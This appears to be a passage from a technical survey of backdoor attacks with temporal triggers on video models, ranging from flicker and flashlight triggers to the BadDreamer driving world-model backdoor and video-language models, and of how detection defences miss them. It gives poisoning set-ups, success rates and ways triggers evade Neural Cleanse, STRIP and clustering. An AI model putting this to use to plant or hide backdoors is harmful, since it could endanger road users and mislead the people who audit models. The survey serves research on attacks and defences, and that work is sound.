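Automatic white balance adjusts the red, green and blue values to remove a colour cast. It stretched the contrast of the brightness trigger in Bhalerao and colleagues' simulations, but it could weaken blue flicker. If a camera scaled the three colours in every frame to have equal averages, it would exactly cancel the trigger's reduction of blue, and the flicker would disappear. A camera that adjusts its colours gradually would leave fast flicker mostly intact. Pony and colleagues had to calibrate their bulb's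 colours for one camera, and an attacker who cannot test the target camera would struggle to do the same.

Neither Guo and colleagues nor Bhalerao and colleagues tested the effect of video compression. Strong flicker should survive it, because compression mainly removes fine detail and flicker changes the whole frame. Weak flicker that reverses with every frame may survive less well, because video formats store frames as differences from neighbouring frames and may discard small differences.

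### The claim that flicker survives re-recording

Guo and colleagues write that changes in average brightness can survive display on a screen and recording by a camera. They cite Xue, He and colleagues' *Robust Backdoor Attacks against Deep Neural Networks in Real Physical World* (2021), but that paper did not test flicker or re-recorded video. Its triggers were a black square, a black triangle and a pair of glasses, which an attacker wore on the face in still photos.

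Xue and colleagues treated changes in brightness as a disturbance that a trigger has to withstand. With the 6-centimetre square on the forehead, an ordinary backdoor succeeded 91% of the time under easy conditions but only 5% under difficult ones, where factors such as distance, angle and lighting changed. They then randomly rotated, rescaled, brightened or darkened the poisoned pictures and added noise to them during training, which raised success under difficult conditions to 78%.

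Their method suggests that an attacker could prepare a flicker backdoor for real cameras by varying the phase, strength and exposure of the flicker in the poisoned clips. However, they applied new random changes in every round of training, which requires control of the training process. An attacker who only supplies data could give each poisoned clip just one fixed variation.

Bhalerao and colleagues made the claim about brightness earlier, in 2019, citing two papers on video watermarking by Haitsma and Kalker (2001) and Zhao and Lagendijk (2002). As they describe them, those results concern slow changes, so they offer little support for Guo and colleagues' two-frame rhythm. A watermark detector can also search a long film for a known pattern, while an authentication network has only a second or two of video.

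Bhalerao and colleagues simulated re-recording by editing each frame separately, so they could not reproduce a bad phase or a long exposure, which depend on when the camera collects light. Their conference slides listed a physical attack as future work, and Guo and colleagues also listed one as future work in 2022.

### A backdoor activated by a flashlight

*Flashy Backdoor* tested a trained backdoor with real light, using an event camera. Such a camera hardly records steady light, so the trigger has to switch on and off. The researchers added flashes covering the whole frame to recordings from DVS-Gesture, leaving at least one normal frame between flashes, and gave those recordings false labels.

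They then recorded four people making gestures in front of a real event camera. Of the recordings, 89 were normal and 78 contained flashes. For the flashes, they held a household flashlight of 75 to 110 lumens 20 centimetres from the sensor, at an angle of 45 degrees. At greater distances, its beam spread too much to produce the trigger properly. A red laser pointer worked from various positions and distances, but they give no figures for these.

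The best backdoored model assigned 97.86% of the flashed recordings to the target class. A clean model did so for 8.97%, so poisoning accounts for most of the success. The backdoor lowered accuracy on normal recordings from 76.40% to 71.53%.

The success rate depended on how well the edited flashes matched the real ones. Most real flashes produced both brightening and darkening events. Models trained on flashes with only one kind of event reached average success rates between 38% and 66%. A model trained on both kinds, but with a trigger only one frame long, reached 32%. The best of the nine settings would probably do somewhat worse on new recordings, because the researchers compared all nine on the same 78 recordings.

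This success does not apply directly to blue flicker in ordinary video. Each recording lasted about six seconds and became 16 frames, so each frame combined events from more than a third of a second. The flashes did not have to match a camera's frame rate, and each flash filled the frame with events. The network may have learned to recognize these crowded frames instead of the rhythm of the flashes.

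Light is useful as a trigger partly because an attacker can switch it off. *FIGhost* (2025), which uses fluorescent ink on traffic signs, points out that many physical triggers affect everyone who passes until somebody removes them. It also notes that people can see the light in a 2024 laser-spot attack and may trace it to the attacker.

### Recording the poisoned data under the same light

None of these experiments trained a temporal backdoor on videos recorded under a flickering lamp. The table lists the light used at test time separately from the trigger in the training data.

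| Study | Trigger in training | Trigger at test time | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhalerao and colleagues | Edited into video | Edited into video, with simulated re-recording | Up to 100% |
| Guo and colleagues | Edited into video | Edited into video | Up to 100% |
| Pony and colleagues | None | LED bulb | Example videos only |
| Li and colleagues | None in the physical test, but the stored photo had real stripes | LED at 0.5 m | 10–40% |
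| *Flashy Backdoor* | Edited into event recordings | Flashlight at 20 cm or laser pointer | Up to 97.86% |

The live test of nods and sideways bends also trained the model on edited data and used real triggers only at test time. The attacker then has to predict how the camera will record the trigger, and a poor prediction can ruin the attack, as it did for the flashes with one kind of event.

An attacker could avoid having to predict the camera's distortions by installing the flickering lamp where the training videos are recorded, which would also require no access to files. If the cameras and lamps were similar during the attack, the training videos would contain many of the same distortions. Bhalerao and colleagues suggested altering the room lighting when people register their faces, when they later identify themselves, or both.

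However, those videos would show real people and carry the correct label "live", so this would be clean-label poisoning. On the LSTM network, blue flicker worked only when the attacker chose the hardest live videos, and someone who controls only the lamp cannot rank the finished videos to find them. I3D was much easier to attack with randomly chosen videos, so it would be the better choice for a first test that uses real light both to train the model and to attack it.

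## Object detection, driving and video-language models that read several frames

Most tests of temporal triggers used models that give one label to a whole clip. An object detector has a different task: it draws a box around each person or car in every frame, and many detectors process one frame at a time. If d(x) stands for the boxes that such a detector draws on frame x, its output for a clip is

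(d(x1), d(x2), …, d(xL)).

A single-frame detector outputs the same boxes for each frame regardless of the order in which the frames are played. An action model that averages frames can at least detect that a clip contains unusually dark ones, but a single-frame detector combines no information across frames, so no temporal trigger can work on it. A flickering lamp might still change its output by darkening single frames, but any equally dark frame would do the same.

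The attacker's aim is different too. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) lists three outcomes from earlier attacks: the detector gives an object the wrong class, misses it, or reports an object that is not there. One earlier attack, Detector Collapse, causes all three across a whole scene. A car could fail to brake for a pedestrian its detector missed, or brake for one that is not there. With a video-language model, the attacker would want a wrong answer, such as that nobody climbed over a shop counter when someone did.

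How long the attack's effect lasts also matters more in object detection than in action recognition. An action recognition model gives each clip a single label, so the attack has to change only one output, but a burglar stays undetected only if the detector misses them in every frame, including those after the trigger has ended.

### How detectors and driving models combine frames

Some video detectors improve each frame's features with those of its neighbours. Flow-guided feature aggregation, an influential design from 2017, uses optical flow to line up the neighbours' features with frame t and then adds them:

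Ft = Σj wj·fj→t.

Here fj→t stands for the features of frame j after alignment, and the weight wj depends on how closely they resemble those of frame t. The standard version uses 21 frames, ten on each side of frame t. Each term depends only on frame j and frame t, so swapping two neighbours only reorders the terms of the sum. The detector can respond to flicker, because it compares frame t with brighter and darker neighbours, but it cannot respond to the order of those neighbours.

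Bird's-eye-view models, which are common in driving research, convert the pictures from several cameras into one map of the road seen from above and detect objects on that map. BEVDet4D combines the current map with the previous one. BEVFormer updates its map at every time step, so that the map at time t is

Bt = G(xt, Bt−1),

and it trains on sequences of four time steps. Order matters in both models, because the current frame and the past enter the calculation in different ways. A reordering trigger is therefore possible in principle, but it has only two to four frames to work with during training.

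The video segmentation model SAM2 processes frames in sequence and stores features of the marked object in a memory bank, which it uses at each new frame. *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models* reports that MedSAM2, a medical version, selects what to keep by confidence and dissimilarity, regardless of temporal order. A trigger based on order would probably be harder to plant in MedSAM2.

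### Attacks on detectors, trackers and segmentation models

No published work appears to show a purely temporal trigger in a video object detector. The recent attacks all use triggers that a single image can contain. *DETOUR* (2026) compares backdoors in object detectors by whether the trigger is visible, works from several viewing angles and works anywhere in the picture, which are all properties of an image pattern. *BadFusion* (2024) uses a pattern in the camera image to attack detectors that combine a camera with LiDAR, a laser distance sensor.

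*CIS-BA* (2025) comes closer, because its trigger is the relative positions of objects in a scene. The attack succeeded more than 97% of the time in complex environments, in tests that included real-world videos. But the tests also used MS-COCO, a collection of still photographs, so one frame is enough to activate the trigger.

Trackers use information from earlier frames, but an attacker can exploit that without a temporal trigger. In *Few-Shot Backdoor Attacks on Visual Object Tracking* (2022), the tracker lost an object even when the object carried the trigger in only one or a few frames.

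The attack on SAM2 is also static. Neither of the attack's two training stages changes the memory, where SAM2 compares frames. An attacker who wanted SAM2 to respond to a rhythm or an order would probably have to train the memory as well. The tests could not have revealed any dependence on time, because every frame of the triggered videos contained the trigger. Ordinary objects edited into the scene, such as a leaf, a traffic cone or a baseball, had success rates of 91.3% to 93.7%, about the same as a coloured square.

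For video anomaly detection, in which a model flags unusual events in surveillance footage, no published backdoor attack appears to exist.

### BadDreamer: erasing a rider from the predicted future

*BadDreamer*, from June 2026, puts a backdoor in a driving system's world model, the network that predicts what will happen next. A second network, the planner, uses the world model's internal representation of that prediction to choose the car's path. When an oncoming delivery rider in yellow is in view, the world model predicts an empty road, and the planner may drive on towards the rider.

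The researchers attacked an open-source world model called VaViM and its planner, VaVAM, using front-camera video from nuScenes. Each example had four context frames, which the model receives, and four future frames, which it learns to predict. To poison an example, the researchers edited the rider into only the context frames, so the model's training target was still ordinary footage without the rider. The rider grows and moves from frame to frame as if approaching, with lighting that matches the weather and time of day. The researchers then trained the planner on correct driving paths while keeping the backdoored world model fixed.

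At the nominal poisoning rate of 5%, each round of training used 1,707 poisoned examples. That is 5% of the 34,149 training and validation examples combined, but about 6% of the 28,130 training examples alone.

*BadDreamer* defines three success measures. The first is the share of triggered examples in which the rider is missing from all four predicted frames. The second is the share in which the planner keeps going although the correct action is to slow down, yield or stop. The third is the share in which both happen. The table gives all three as percentages, first for examples with the rider in all four context frames, then for a set that also includes examples with the rider in only some of those frames.

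| World model | Context frames with the rider | Rider erased | Unsafe action | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | All four | 18.8 | 17.5 | 12.5 |
| No poisoning | Looser rule | 11.3 | 8.7 | 5.7 |
| 2.5% poisoned | All four | 86.2 | 83.8 | 70.0 |
| 2.5% poisoned | Looser rule | 77.6 | 72.5 | 61.2 |
| 5% poisoned | All four | 92.5 | 90.3 | 86.2 |
| 5% poisoned | Looser rule | 78.4 | 75.3 | 64.8 |

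The poisoned models performed slightly better than the unpoisoned one on ordinary video, in both picture quality and the accuracy of the planned path, so routine testing would not have exposed them. The planning results come from recorded video, and the system did not steer a car, even in simulation.

The backdoor depends heavily on the rider's appearance. The poisoned model's predictions omitted a rider in blue, edited into matching scenes, 34.2% of the time, and a yellow bicycle 39.9% of the time. The blue rider presumably left similar traces of editing, so such traces cannot explain most of the trigger's 92.5% rate. But both rates are about twice the unpoisoned model's 18.8% rate for the yellow rider, so the backdoor probably also responds, more weakly, to things that resemble its trigger.

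### Whether the rider has to stay in view

The researchers illustrate their test of duration, comparing a rider in all four context frames with one in only the last two, but report no success rate for it. The closest evidence comes from the looser rule, under which the 5% model erased the rider 78.4% of the time instead of 92.5%. They take this gap as a sign that the backdoor responds more reliably to a trigger that persists.

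The unpoisoned model's results weaken that conclusion, because it also lost the rider less often under the looser rule. Subtracting its rate from each poisoned model's rate gives the increase due to poisoning. For the 5% model, the increase was 73.7 percentage points with the rider in all four frames and 67.1 under the looser rule. For the 2.5% model, it was 67.4 and 66.3. The subtraction removes most of the apparent effect of duration on erasure. A larger difference remains for the combined failure at 5% poisoning, where the increases were 73.7 and 59.1 points.

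Chance may explain some of this. The paper lists 14 triggered validation examples for the 2.5% setting and 28 for the 5% setting. No whole number of examples out of 28 gives 92.5%, so the rates must come from a test set of a different, unstated size. If that set also had about 28 examples, the drop from 92.5% to 78.4% would be roughly four examples. The looser rule also mixes examples that show the rider in different numbers of frames. If half of them showed the rider in all four frames, the success rate for the other half would be about 64%.

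A model can add up evidence from four pictures of a yellow rider without using their order, much as some action models seemed to add up weak responses to a patch. Even a clear effect of duration would therefore not make the trigger temporal. Every context frame contains a complete rider whose size and position change between frames, so the trigger is frame-varying. Reversing the four context frames would test whether the trigger also depends on the rider approaching the car, because the rider would then move away from it. If the model still erased the rider, the approach would not be part of the trigger.

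World models are nevertheless a promising target for a true temporal trigger. To predict whether a car will come closer or move away, a model has to use the order of its context frames, so normal training already encourages the sensitivity to frame order that such a trigger needs.

### Sequences of commands and positions of cars

In *BadAction*, the trigger is spread over time in the user's commands, not in the pictures. It consists of four camera moves in a fixed order: straight, left, straight, right. After this sequence, the picture froze in 91.0% of tests by an automatic measure and in 89.6% according to ten volunteers. *BadAction* tested sequences of two to five moves, and four worked best. It did not test the same four moves in a different order, so the model may have learned to respond to the mixture of moves rather than their order. The attack also worsened the video generated from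 ordinary commands, raising a standard measure of the distance between generated and real video from 345.7 to 759.1.

The driving agents that Chen and colleagues attacked do not process camera frames either. Their input is a list of numbers giving the car's heading and speed and LiDAR-based information about its surroundings. The trigger is a manoeuvre by other cars, but an agent that chooses each action from the present state alone has no record of how those cars reached their positions. It could only learn to react to their arrangement at that moment, just as a skeleton model might learn a bent posture instead of the act of bending. This may be one reason a single overtaking car activated a backdoor meant to require two.

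### What a video-language model receives

Video-language models also rely on clip sampling. *Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?* (2026) describes this step as

S = π(V, q), with |S| = K,

where the sampler π chooses K frames from the video V and may take the user's question q into account. *Poisoning Prompt-Guided Sampling in Video Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of sampler, and each would treat a temporal trigger differently.

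A uniform sampler takes frames at fixed intervals. *ORDO* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how these models learn motion, sampled two frames per second, up to 64 frames. At that rate, a flicker that alternates with every frame disappears from the sampled frames of a 24-frame-per-second video but survives in those of a 30-frame-per-second one. In a three-minute video, the 64-frame limit puts the sampled frames about 2.8 seconds apart, so a one-second nod has about a 36% chance of appearing in one of them and cannot appear in two.

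The second kind of sampler discards frames that closely resemble their neighbours, so it would remove the repeated frames that make up the frame-lag trigger. The third kind selects frames relevant to the question, so an attacker who does not know the question cannot predict the spacing between frames.

*Caved or Convinced* (2026) states that a model can answer questions about the order of two events only if the sampler includes a frame of each. The same condition applies to a trigger that consists of two events in a certain order, so an attacker should make each event last longer than the sampling interval.

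Sampling and pooling would probably also dilute the Fourier trigger and the weak blue flicker. *VidDoS* (2026), which attacks video-language models without a backdoor to make them produce needlessly long answers, found that these steps dilute faint noise spread over whole frames. It therefore uses a concentrated patch that is identical in every frame.

No published study appears to have planted a backdoor with a temporal trigger in a video-language model. It is hard to find attacks that train any kind of backdoor into a model that answers questions about video. Published attacks such as *VidDoS* instead manipulate the video given to an already trained model.

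### Whether these models can learn order

Trained video-language models often make little use of frame order. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) shuffled the frames of face videos, and Qwen3-VL's score on one dataset rose slightly, from 0.5511 to 0.5538. The scores of two specialized video encoders, MAE-DFER and HiCMAE, fell sharply on a similar test. Both encoders learn by reconstructing hidden parts of their input, so self-supervised training can produce models that depend on frame order.

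The effect of shuffling frames varies with the task. In *Moment-Video* (2026), a test about brief events, shuffling lowered the accuracy of three recent models by 2.4 to 7.9 percentage points, while removing the frames that showed the event lowered it by 7.7 to 15 points. Larger models are not necessarily better at recognizing temporal anomalies. In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026), the larger of two Qwen2.5-VL models recognized 56.2% of spatial anomalies, compared with 19.3% for the smaller one, but still under 3% of temporal ones. Hradil and Sánchez Villegas tested five models on driving sequences, and the best detected swapped frames with 53.9% accuracy, barely above guessing.

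A backdoor might still be able to teach a model to use frame order. Luan and colleagues trained three kinds of video-language model on 4,000 artificial clips whose labels depend on frame order, such as a ball speeding up or slowing down. They left the vision encoder unchanged and trained small adapters added to the language model, using each clip once. They then tested the models on questions about motion in other videos, with the frames in their original order, shuffled or reversed. These are the accuracies in per cent for two of the models.

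| Model | Original order | Shuffled | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32.1 | 23.3 | 22.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained on order | 54.6 | 25.6 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 33.6 | 24.9 | 24.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on order | 48.6 | 24.3 | 23.7 |

The training helped only when the frames were in order. On reversed clips, the trained Qwen3.5-9B often gave the answer that fits the reversed motion, such as "decelerating" for a clip that originally sped up. It did so for 54.5% of the questions that have such an opposite answer, up from 19.9% before training.

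Luan and colleagues also looked for the information inside the models. Before training, a simple classifier could tell from the middle layers of Qwen3.5-9B whether an object was speeding up or slowing down, with 84% accuracy, but the model's own answers were no better than chance (52%). After training, the model answered correctly 90% of the time. A model that fails a question about order may therefore still have the signal a backdoor would need. In Molmo2-8B, which encodes each frame separately, the classifier could detect little before training but was 86% accurate afterwards, so training created the signal in that model.

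Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. A model in *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scored 58.1 on pairs of questions about opposite events, but only 13.2, about the level of guessing, when it received the same 32 frames in shuffled order.

A backdoor would be harder to teach than these skills because an attacker usually controls only a small share of the training data, whereas all 4,000 artificial clips trained the model on order. At a poisoning rate of 5%, a training set would need 80,000 clips to include 4,000 poisoned ones. However, a backdoor needs only one signal and one wrong answer, while Luan and colleagues taught six kinds of motion.

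### The same frames in two orders

Luan and colleagues give a condition that training data must meet if a model is to learn order and nothing else. Let M(V) be the collection of frames in clip V without their order. For two labels c and c′, the condition is

P(M(V) | q, c) = P(M(V) | q, c′).

Each collection of frames must occur equally often under both labels. A model that ignores the order of the frames then cannot tell the labels apart better than by guessing.

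An experiment on this principle could settle whether a video object detector can learn a purely temporal trigger. Take four frames and have the detector find the pedestrians in the last one. The trigger exchanges the first and third:

(x1, x2, x3, x4) → (x3, x2, x1, x4).

Both versions contain the same frames and end with the same one, so their correct boxes are identical. For some training examples, the attacker adds the exchanged version without the pedestrians' boxes and keeps the original with all its boxes. Both versions must appear equally often to meet the condition exactly for those examples.

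After training, the researchers would run the detector on both orders of new examples and count the pedestrians that it finds in the original order but misses in the exchanged one. A detector trained without poisoning needs the same test, because the exchange may disturb detection by itself. A single-frame detector should draw the same boxes in both orders, and so should flow-guided aggregation when all four frames are in its window. Identical boxes would confirm that the exchange had not altered the pictures. BEVFormer and similar models could respond differently to the two orders. They also receive data on the car's own movement, which would have to stay in its original order, or the model could detect the exchange without using the pictures.

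The detector might learn to react to any jumbled sequence instead of just this one. Adding a third order, such as (x2, x1, x3, x4), to the training data with the correct boxes would discourage that. Testing the detector on orders that were not in the training data would show how specific its response is.

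## Whether inspection and existing defences find these triggers

Researchers often call temporal triggers stealthy because existing defences miss them. Most of these defences come from image research. Some examine a trained model, some the training data and some each new input, so one defence may detect a trigger that another misses.

### How the defences work

Neural Cleanse looks for shortcuts in a trained model. For each class k, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign other inputs to that class. With m as the mask and t as the pattern, it minimizes

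Σi −log pk((1 − m)·xi + m·t) + λ·|m|,

where |m| is the area of the mask and λ sets the penalty on large patches. In a backdoored model, the target class should need an unusually small patch, because the model already responds to one. The anomaly index is a class's distance from the median patch size, divided by the median of all such distances. If five classes need patches of 900, 950, 1,000, 1,050 and 200 pixels, the median size is 950 and the median distance is 50, so the last class has an index of 750/50 = 15. An index above 2 raises the alarm.

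TABOR works similarly but also penalizes scattered or oversized patches. PT-RED searches for a faint pattern added to the whole picture and measures its strength instead of its area.

STRIP tests each new input by blending it with many clean ones and running the model on every blend. For a clean input, the predictions usually vary. If a trigger survives the blending, the model keeps predicting the target class, so unusually uniform predictions suggest that the input contains a trigger.

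Activation clustering and spectral signatures filter the training data by comparing the features that the network computes for examples with the same label. Clustering divides the examples into two groups and treats the smaller group as poisoned if the groups are distinct enough. The spectral method finds the direction in which the features vary most and removes the examples that lie furthest out along it.

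Pruning switches off neurons that are rarely active on clean inputs, because the backdoor may depend on them. Distillation fine-tunes a copy of the model on clean data, then trains the original to match the copy's internal activity.

### Searching for a trigger in 4.8 million values

For a still image, Neural Cleanse has to find a pattern of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Hammoud and colleagues note that a 32-frame clip needs 32 times as many, about 4.8 million, and they left such methods out of their tests because of the computation required. The defender also has to run a video model at every step and repeat the search for every class. Li and colleagues saved time by searching only the first ten of UCF-101's 101 classes, which included the target, but a real defender would not know which ten to choose.

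A search that assumes the same pattern in every frame is smaller, but it cannot represent a trigger that changes over time. UNICORN, a more general method, also searches for the kind of transformation that the attacker used. Li and colleagues considered it too computationally demanding for video.

A defender who suspects a particular kind of trigger can search far fewer values. A flicker of whole frames needs only one number per colour and frame, or 96 numbers for 32 frames. *Temporal Poisoning* includes a search of this kind for event-camera data, with one multiplier for each of the 16 time bins. The search found a concentrated burst in all six combinations of network and dataset. The multipliers' departure from a flat profile measured between 1.19 and 1.80. If this measure is an average over the bins, its maximum is 1.875, reached when everything is in one bin.

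However, they searched for one profile per model instead of one per class and give no cost for a clean model, so it is unclear whether the method can distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one. A search this small also covers only the kind of trigger the defender has guessed. For example, searching 96 brightness values would not find a trigger that consists of a nod.

### The frequency trigger against image defences

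Li and colleagues tested their frequency trigger and five image triggers on SlowFast networks trained on UCF-101. The first three rows of the table give the anomaly index of the true target class, and the remaining rows give percentages. STRIP's threshold allowed false alarms on 15% of clean clips. Unlearning means training the model on correctly labelled clips that contain a reconstructed trigger.

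| Test | Frequency trigger | BadNet | Blend | SIG | WaNet | FTrojan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse, index | 0.1 | 134.1 | 173.1 | 269.2 | 166.7 | 3.4 |
| PT-RED, index | 1.6 | 13.5 | 9.6 | 2.3 | 23.5 | 2.7 |
| TABOR, index | 0.2 | 7.2 | 18.7 | 15.5 | 120.6 | 1.9 |
| STRIP, triggered clips found | 25.7 | 93.5 | 96.8 | 98.8 | 24.5 | 24.9 |
| Clustering, poisoned clips found | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.9 | 22.3 | 0.0 |
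| Attack success, no defence | 97.9 | 98.6 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 95.3 | 83.4 |
| Attack success after pruning | 86.8 | 61.7 | 92.9 | 96.8 | 89.7 | 8.0 |
| Attack success after distillation | 86.1 | 98.3 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Attack success after unlearning | 97.9 | 49.3 | 84.9 | 22.9 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

Li and colleagues write that the three reconstruction methods detect every attack except theirs, which they say escapes because it is spread over the whole video. But TABOR gives FTrojan an index of 1.9, also below the threshold of 2, so it misses that attack too. Under PT-RED, the frequency trigger and SIG differ by only 0.7.

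The Neural Cleanse result is the clearest, with an anomaly index of 0.1 for the frequency trigger and at least 3.4 for the others. The very high indices mean less than they seem to, because the index divides by a number close to zero when most classes need patches of nearly the same size. *Temporal Poisoning* limits its index for this reason. Li and colleagues give the index only for the class they knew to be the target, whereas a defender would have to use the highest index among all classes. They also do not report the indices of a clean model.

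STRIP found about as few clips with the frequency trigger, which is spread over time, as with WaNet or FTrojan, which Li and colleagues applied to each frame separately. Guessing at random would find 15%, so STRIP hardly worked on any of the three. All three triggers change the picture only slightly. These results don't support the idea that spreading a trigger over time hides it.

Clustering failed in nearly every test, perhaps partly because of the set-up. The method splits clips into two groups and treats the smaller one as poisoned, but Li and colleagues relabelled 20% of the clips from every class as the target class. That class therefore contained roughly 2,000 altered clips and about 100 real ones, so even a perfect split would have led the defender to remove the real clips.

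Pruning and distillation each lowered the frequency trigger's success rate by about 11 percentage points. Distillation barely affected the three image triggers, BadNet, Blend and SIG. Unlearning changed neither the frequency trigger's success rate nor the model's clean accuracy, perhaps because no class was flagged and the researchers had no trigger to unlearn.

Only the methods that rely on reconstruction give clearly different results for the frequency trigger than for other triggers, and its spread over time may not be the main reason. Most of the trigger's energy lies in a pulse around the first frame. A search that repeats one pattern in every frame could not reproduce that pulse, but a search limited to the first frame might, and it would have no more values to find than a search on a still image. Li and colleagues do not say whether their search used one pattern for the whole clip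 or a different one for each frame.

The optimized patch of Zhao and colleagues also kept Neural Cleanse's score below the detection threshold, although the patch is visible in every frame. They explain that the patches Neural Cleanse finds for other classes affect the network much as the trigger does, so the target class does not stand out. An attacker can therefore evade Neural Cleanse without using timing to hide the trigger.

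### Filtering the training clips

Spectral signatures did much better against the same patch. Zhao and colleagues applied the method to a target class with 71 clean clips and 30 poisoned ones. It removed 29 of the 30 when the poisoned clips contained only the patch, 28 when they also contained the disturbance that weakens their original content, and 12 when they contained the disturbance but no patch. The method usually removes one and a half times the expected number of poisoned examples. If the researchers followed that rule, they also discarded 16 clean clips in the first test and 17 in the second. They do not report the attack's success after retraining on the filtered class.

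Random cropping, rotation and frame sampling during training, which require no detection, reduced the patch's success rate from 82.2% to 56.3%.

Hammoud and colleagues compared the clusters with features from clean test clips, so they didn't have to assume that the smaller cluster was the poisoned one. They tested BadNet, SIG, FTrojan and two triggers that imitate ordinary video faults.

| Trigger | Poisoned clips removed | Clean clips removed |
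|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 33.77% | 14.25% |
| SIG | 34.21% | 15.17% |
| FTrojan | 34.12% | 13.00% |
| Frame lag | 0.00% | 13.08% |
| Motion blur | 0.00% | 12.82% |

Clustering missed every clip poisoned with frame lag, but it also missed every clip with motion blur, which is visible in single frames. Its failure on frame lag is therefore not good evidence that it cannot find timing triggers. Clustering also helped little against the image triggers, where it removed a third of the poisoned clips and about 14% of the clean ones. That lowers the poisoning rate from 10% to about 8%, which is probably still enough for the backdoor to work.

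STRIP also missed frame lag, and here there is a simple explanation. When the video freezes, two successive frames are identical. After an equal blend with another clip c, the difference between those frames is

(x + cj+1)/2 − (x + cj)/2 = (cj+1 − cj)/2,

which is the other clip's movement at half strength. The blended video no longer freezes, so the model has no trigger to respond to. Flicker should survive blending better, because adding a steady clip halves its strength but leaves the rhythm intact. No published test seems to have checked this.

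Hammoud and colleagues found that pruning did not stop attacks that used image triggers or video faults. On Kinetics-Sounds, pruning reduced clean accuracy to chance while the attacks still succeeded at a high rate.

### Movements of a skeleton

The studies of skeleton data test general methods for repairing a model, but not frame-by-frame inspection. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Physical World Backdoor Attacks against Skeleton Action Recognition*, tested two of these methods against the sideways bend. One removes the network channels whose output can change most when the input changes slightly. The other sorts the training sequences into clean, poisoned and uncertain, then trains the model to forget the poisoned sequences and relearn the clean ones.

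Neither method lowered the attack's success rate much. Across three networks and three poisoning rates, the largest drop was 0.26 percentage points for the first and 2.96 for the second. STRIP produced similar distributions for clean and triggered sequences.

Zheng and colleagues considered trigger reconstruction incompatible with their attack. Searching for a patch of pixels makes little sense for joint positions, but a defender could search for a movement instead. A few numbers are enough to describe a bend or nod, such as the joint, the angle, the starting time and the duration. There are many possible movements, but far fewer than possible 32-frame patterns.

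They also measured stealth by comparing the distribution of joint angles in the poisoned dataset with that in the original. The difference grew with the poisoning rate. For nodding on the 120-class dataset, one of their two measures rose from 0.003 with 0.1% of the data poisoned to 0.087 with 5%. Because the comparison covers the whole dataset, a few very strange sequences among thousands of normal ones would give a low value. It therefore does not show whether someone watching those sequences would notice the added movement.

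### Changes of order and timing in event data

Whether a defence can find a timing trigger in event-camera data depends on what it adds up. The triggers in *Temporal Poisoning* change when events occur but leave the total at every pixel unchanged. A version of STRIP that first summed each recording over time therefore found only 1% of triggered recordings, the same as its false-alarm rate. A version that kept the time bins rarely did better, because blending in another recording's events disguised the change in timing.

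Spectral signatures sometimes worked even though the researchers averaged the features over time. For events squeezed into one bin, the method found every poisoned recording in two of the six combinations of network and dataset, with false alarms on 1% of clean recordings, but its results were inconsistent in the other four. Neural Cleanse used a fixed image pattern, which cannot represent a change of timing, yet it flagged the right class in two of three runs on one spiking transformer. Evidently, a small change to the picture could also easily make the poisoned transformer predict the target class.

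*T-Backdoor* tested triggers based on speed changes, delays and frame swaps against a wider range of repairs. On N-MNIST and CIFAR10-DVS, most repairs left the attack success rate near 100%. On N-Caltech101, the timing triggers were sometimes easier to remove than a static square, as the success rates below show (in per cent).

| Repair | Static square | Speed | Delay | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
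| None | 98.42 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 99.87 |
| Pruning, then fine-tuning | 99.64 | 83.78 | 45.56 | 23.04 |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 98.42 | 100.00 | 26.13 | 99.87 |
| Removing sensitive channels | 98.66 | 95.11 | 100.00 | 43.37 |

Pruning and fine-tuning cut the swap trigger's success rate to 23% and lowered clean accuracy only from 74.61% to 70.23%. No single repair worked on all three timing triggers (swap, delay and speed), so a defender who didn't know which trigger was used could not have chosen the right repair in advance. The timing triggers held up better against detection. STRIP found nearly all inputs with the static square but could not reliably find inputs with the timing triggers.

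The researchers also report that swapping frames causes no change at all in the distribution of events over frames. Their printed formula does not give this result. If four frames contain 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the events, exchanging the first and third gives

0.1·ln(0.1/0.3) + 0.3·ln(0.3/0.1) = 0.22,

not zero. Their program probably compared the event counts without keeping track of which frame each belonged to. A comparison of this kind cannot find a swap, whereas one that keeps the positions might.

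### Hidden from a defence, from a viewer or from a single frame

A trigger may evade a defence built for images, go unnoticed by viewers or leave every frame unaltered, but having one of these properties doesn't guarantee the others. Neural Cleanse failed to detect Zhao and colleagues' patch, which is plainly visible in every frame. Swapping two distant frames leaves each picture unaltered, but viewers may easily notice the jump when the video plays. The frequency trigger is very faint, but a sensitive detector might find it in the first frame.

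For the attacks discussed here, only the student survey by Xie, Yan and Hong seems to have had people watch moving videos to look for a trigger. Their trigger was a faint noise patch present in every frame, so the results are little evidence of whether people would notice flicker, lag or reordering. Hammoud and colleagues describe lag, blur and compression glitches as natural to a human inspector but report no test with viewers. Li and colleagues rely on two measures of image quality. The ten volunteers in *BadAction* judged whether the generated video froze, which is the attack's effect, not its trigger.

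Image-quality measures that compare frames in the same position can also mislead. *Temporal Poisoning* reports an average structural similarity of only 0.20 between corresponding frames when an N-MNIST recording is shifted by half its length. Each frame was still an unaltered frame from elsewhere in the recording, so an inspector who looked at one without the original would have found nothing wrong.

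### Average colour over time

Flicker of the whole picture is probably the easiest temporal trigger to find with a program that uses time. Let bj be the average blue value of frame j. The program plots these averages and uses a Fourier transform to measure how strongly they vary at each frequency. At half the frame rate, the calculation is simply

|b1 − b2 + b3 − b4 + …|.

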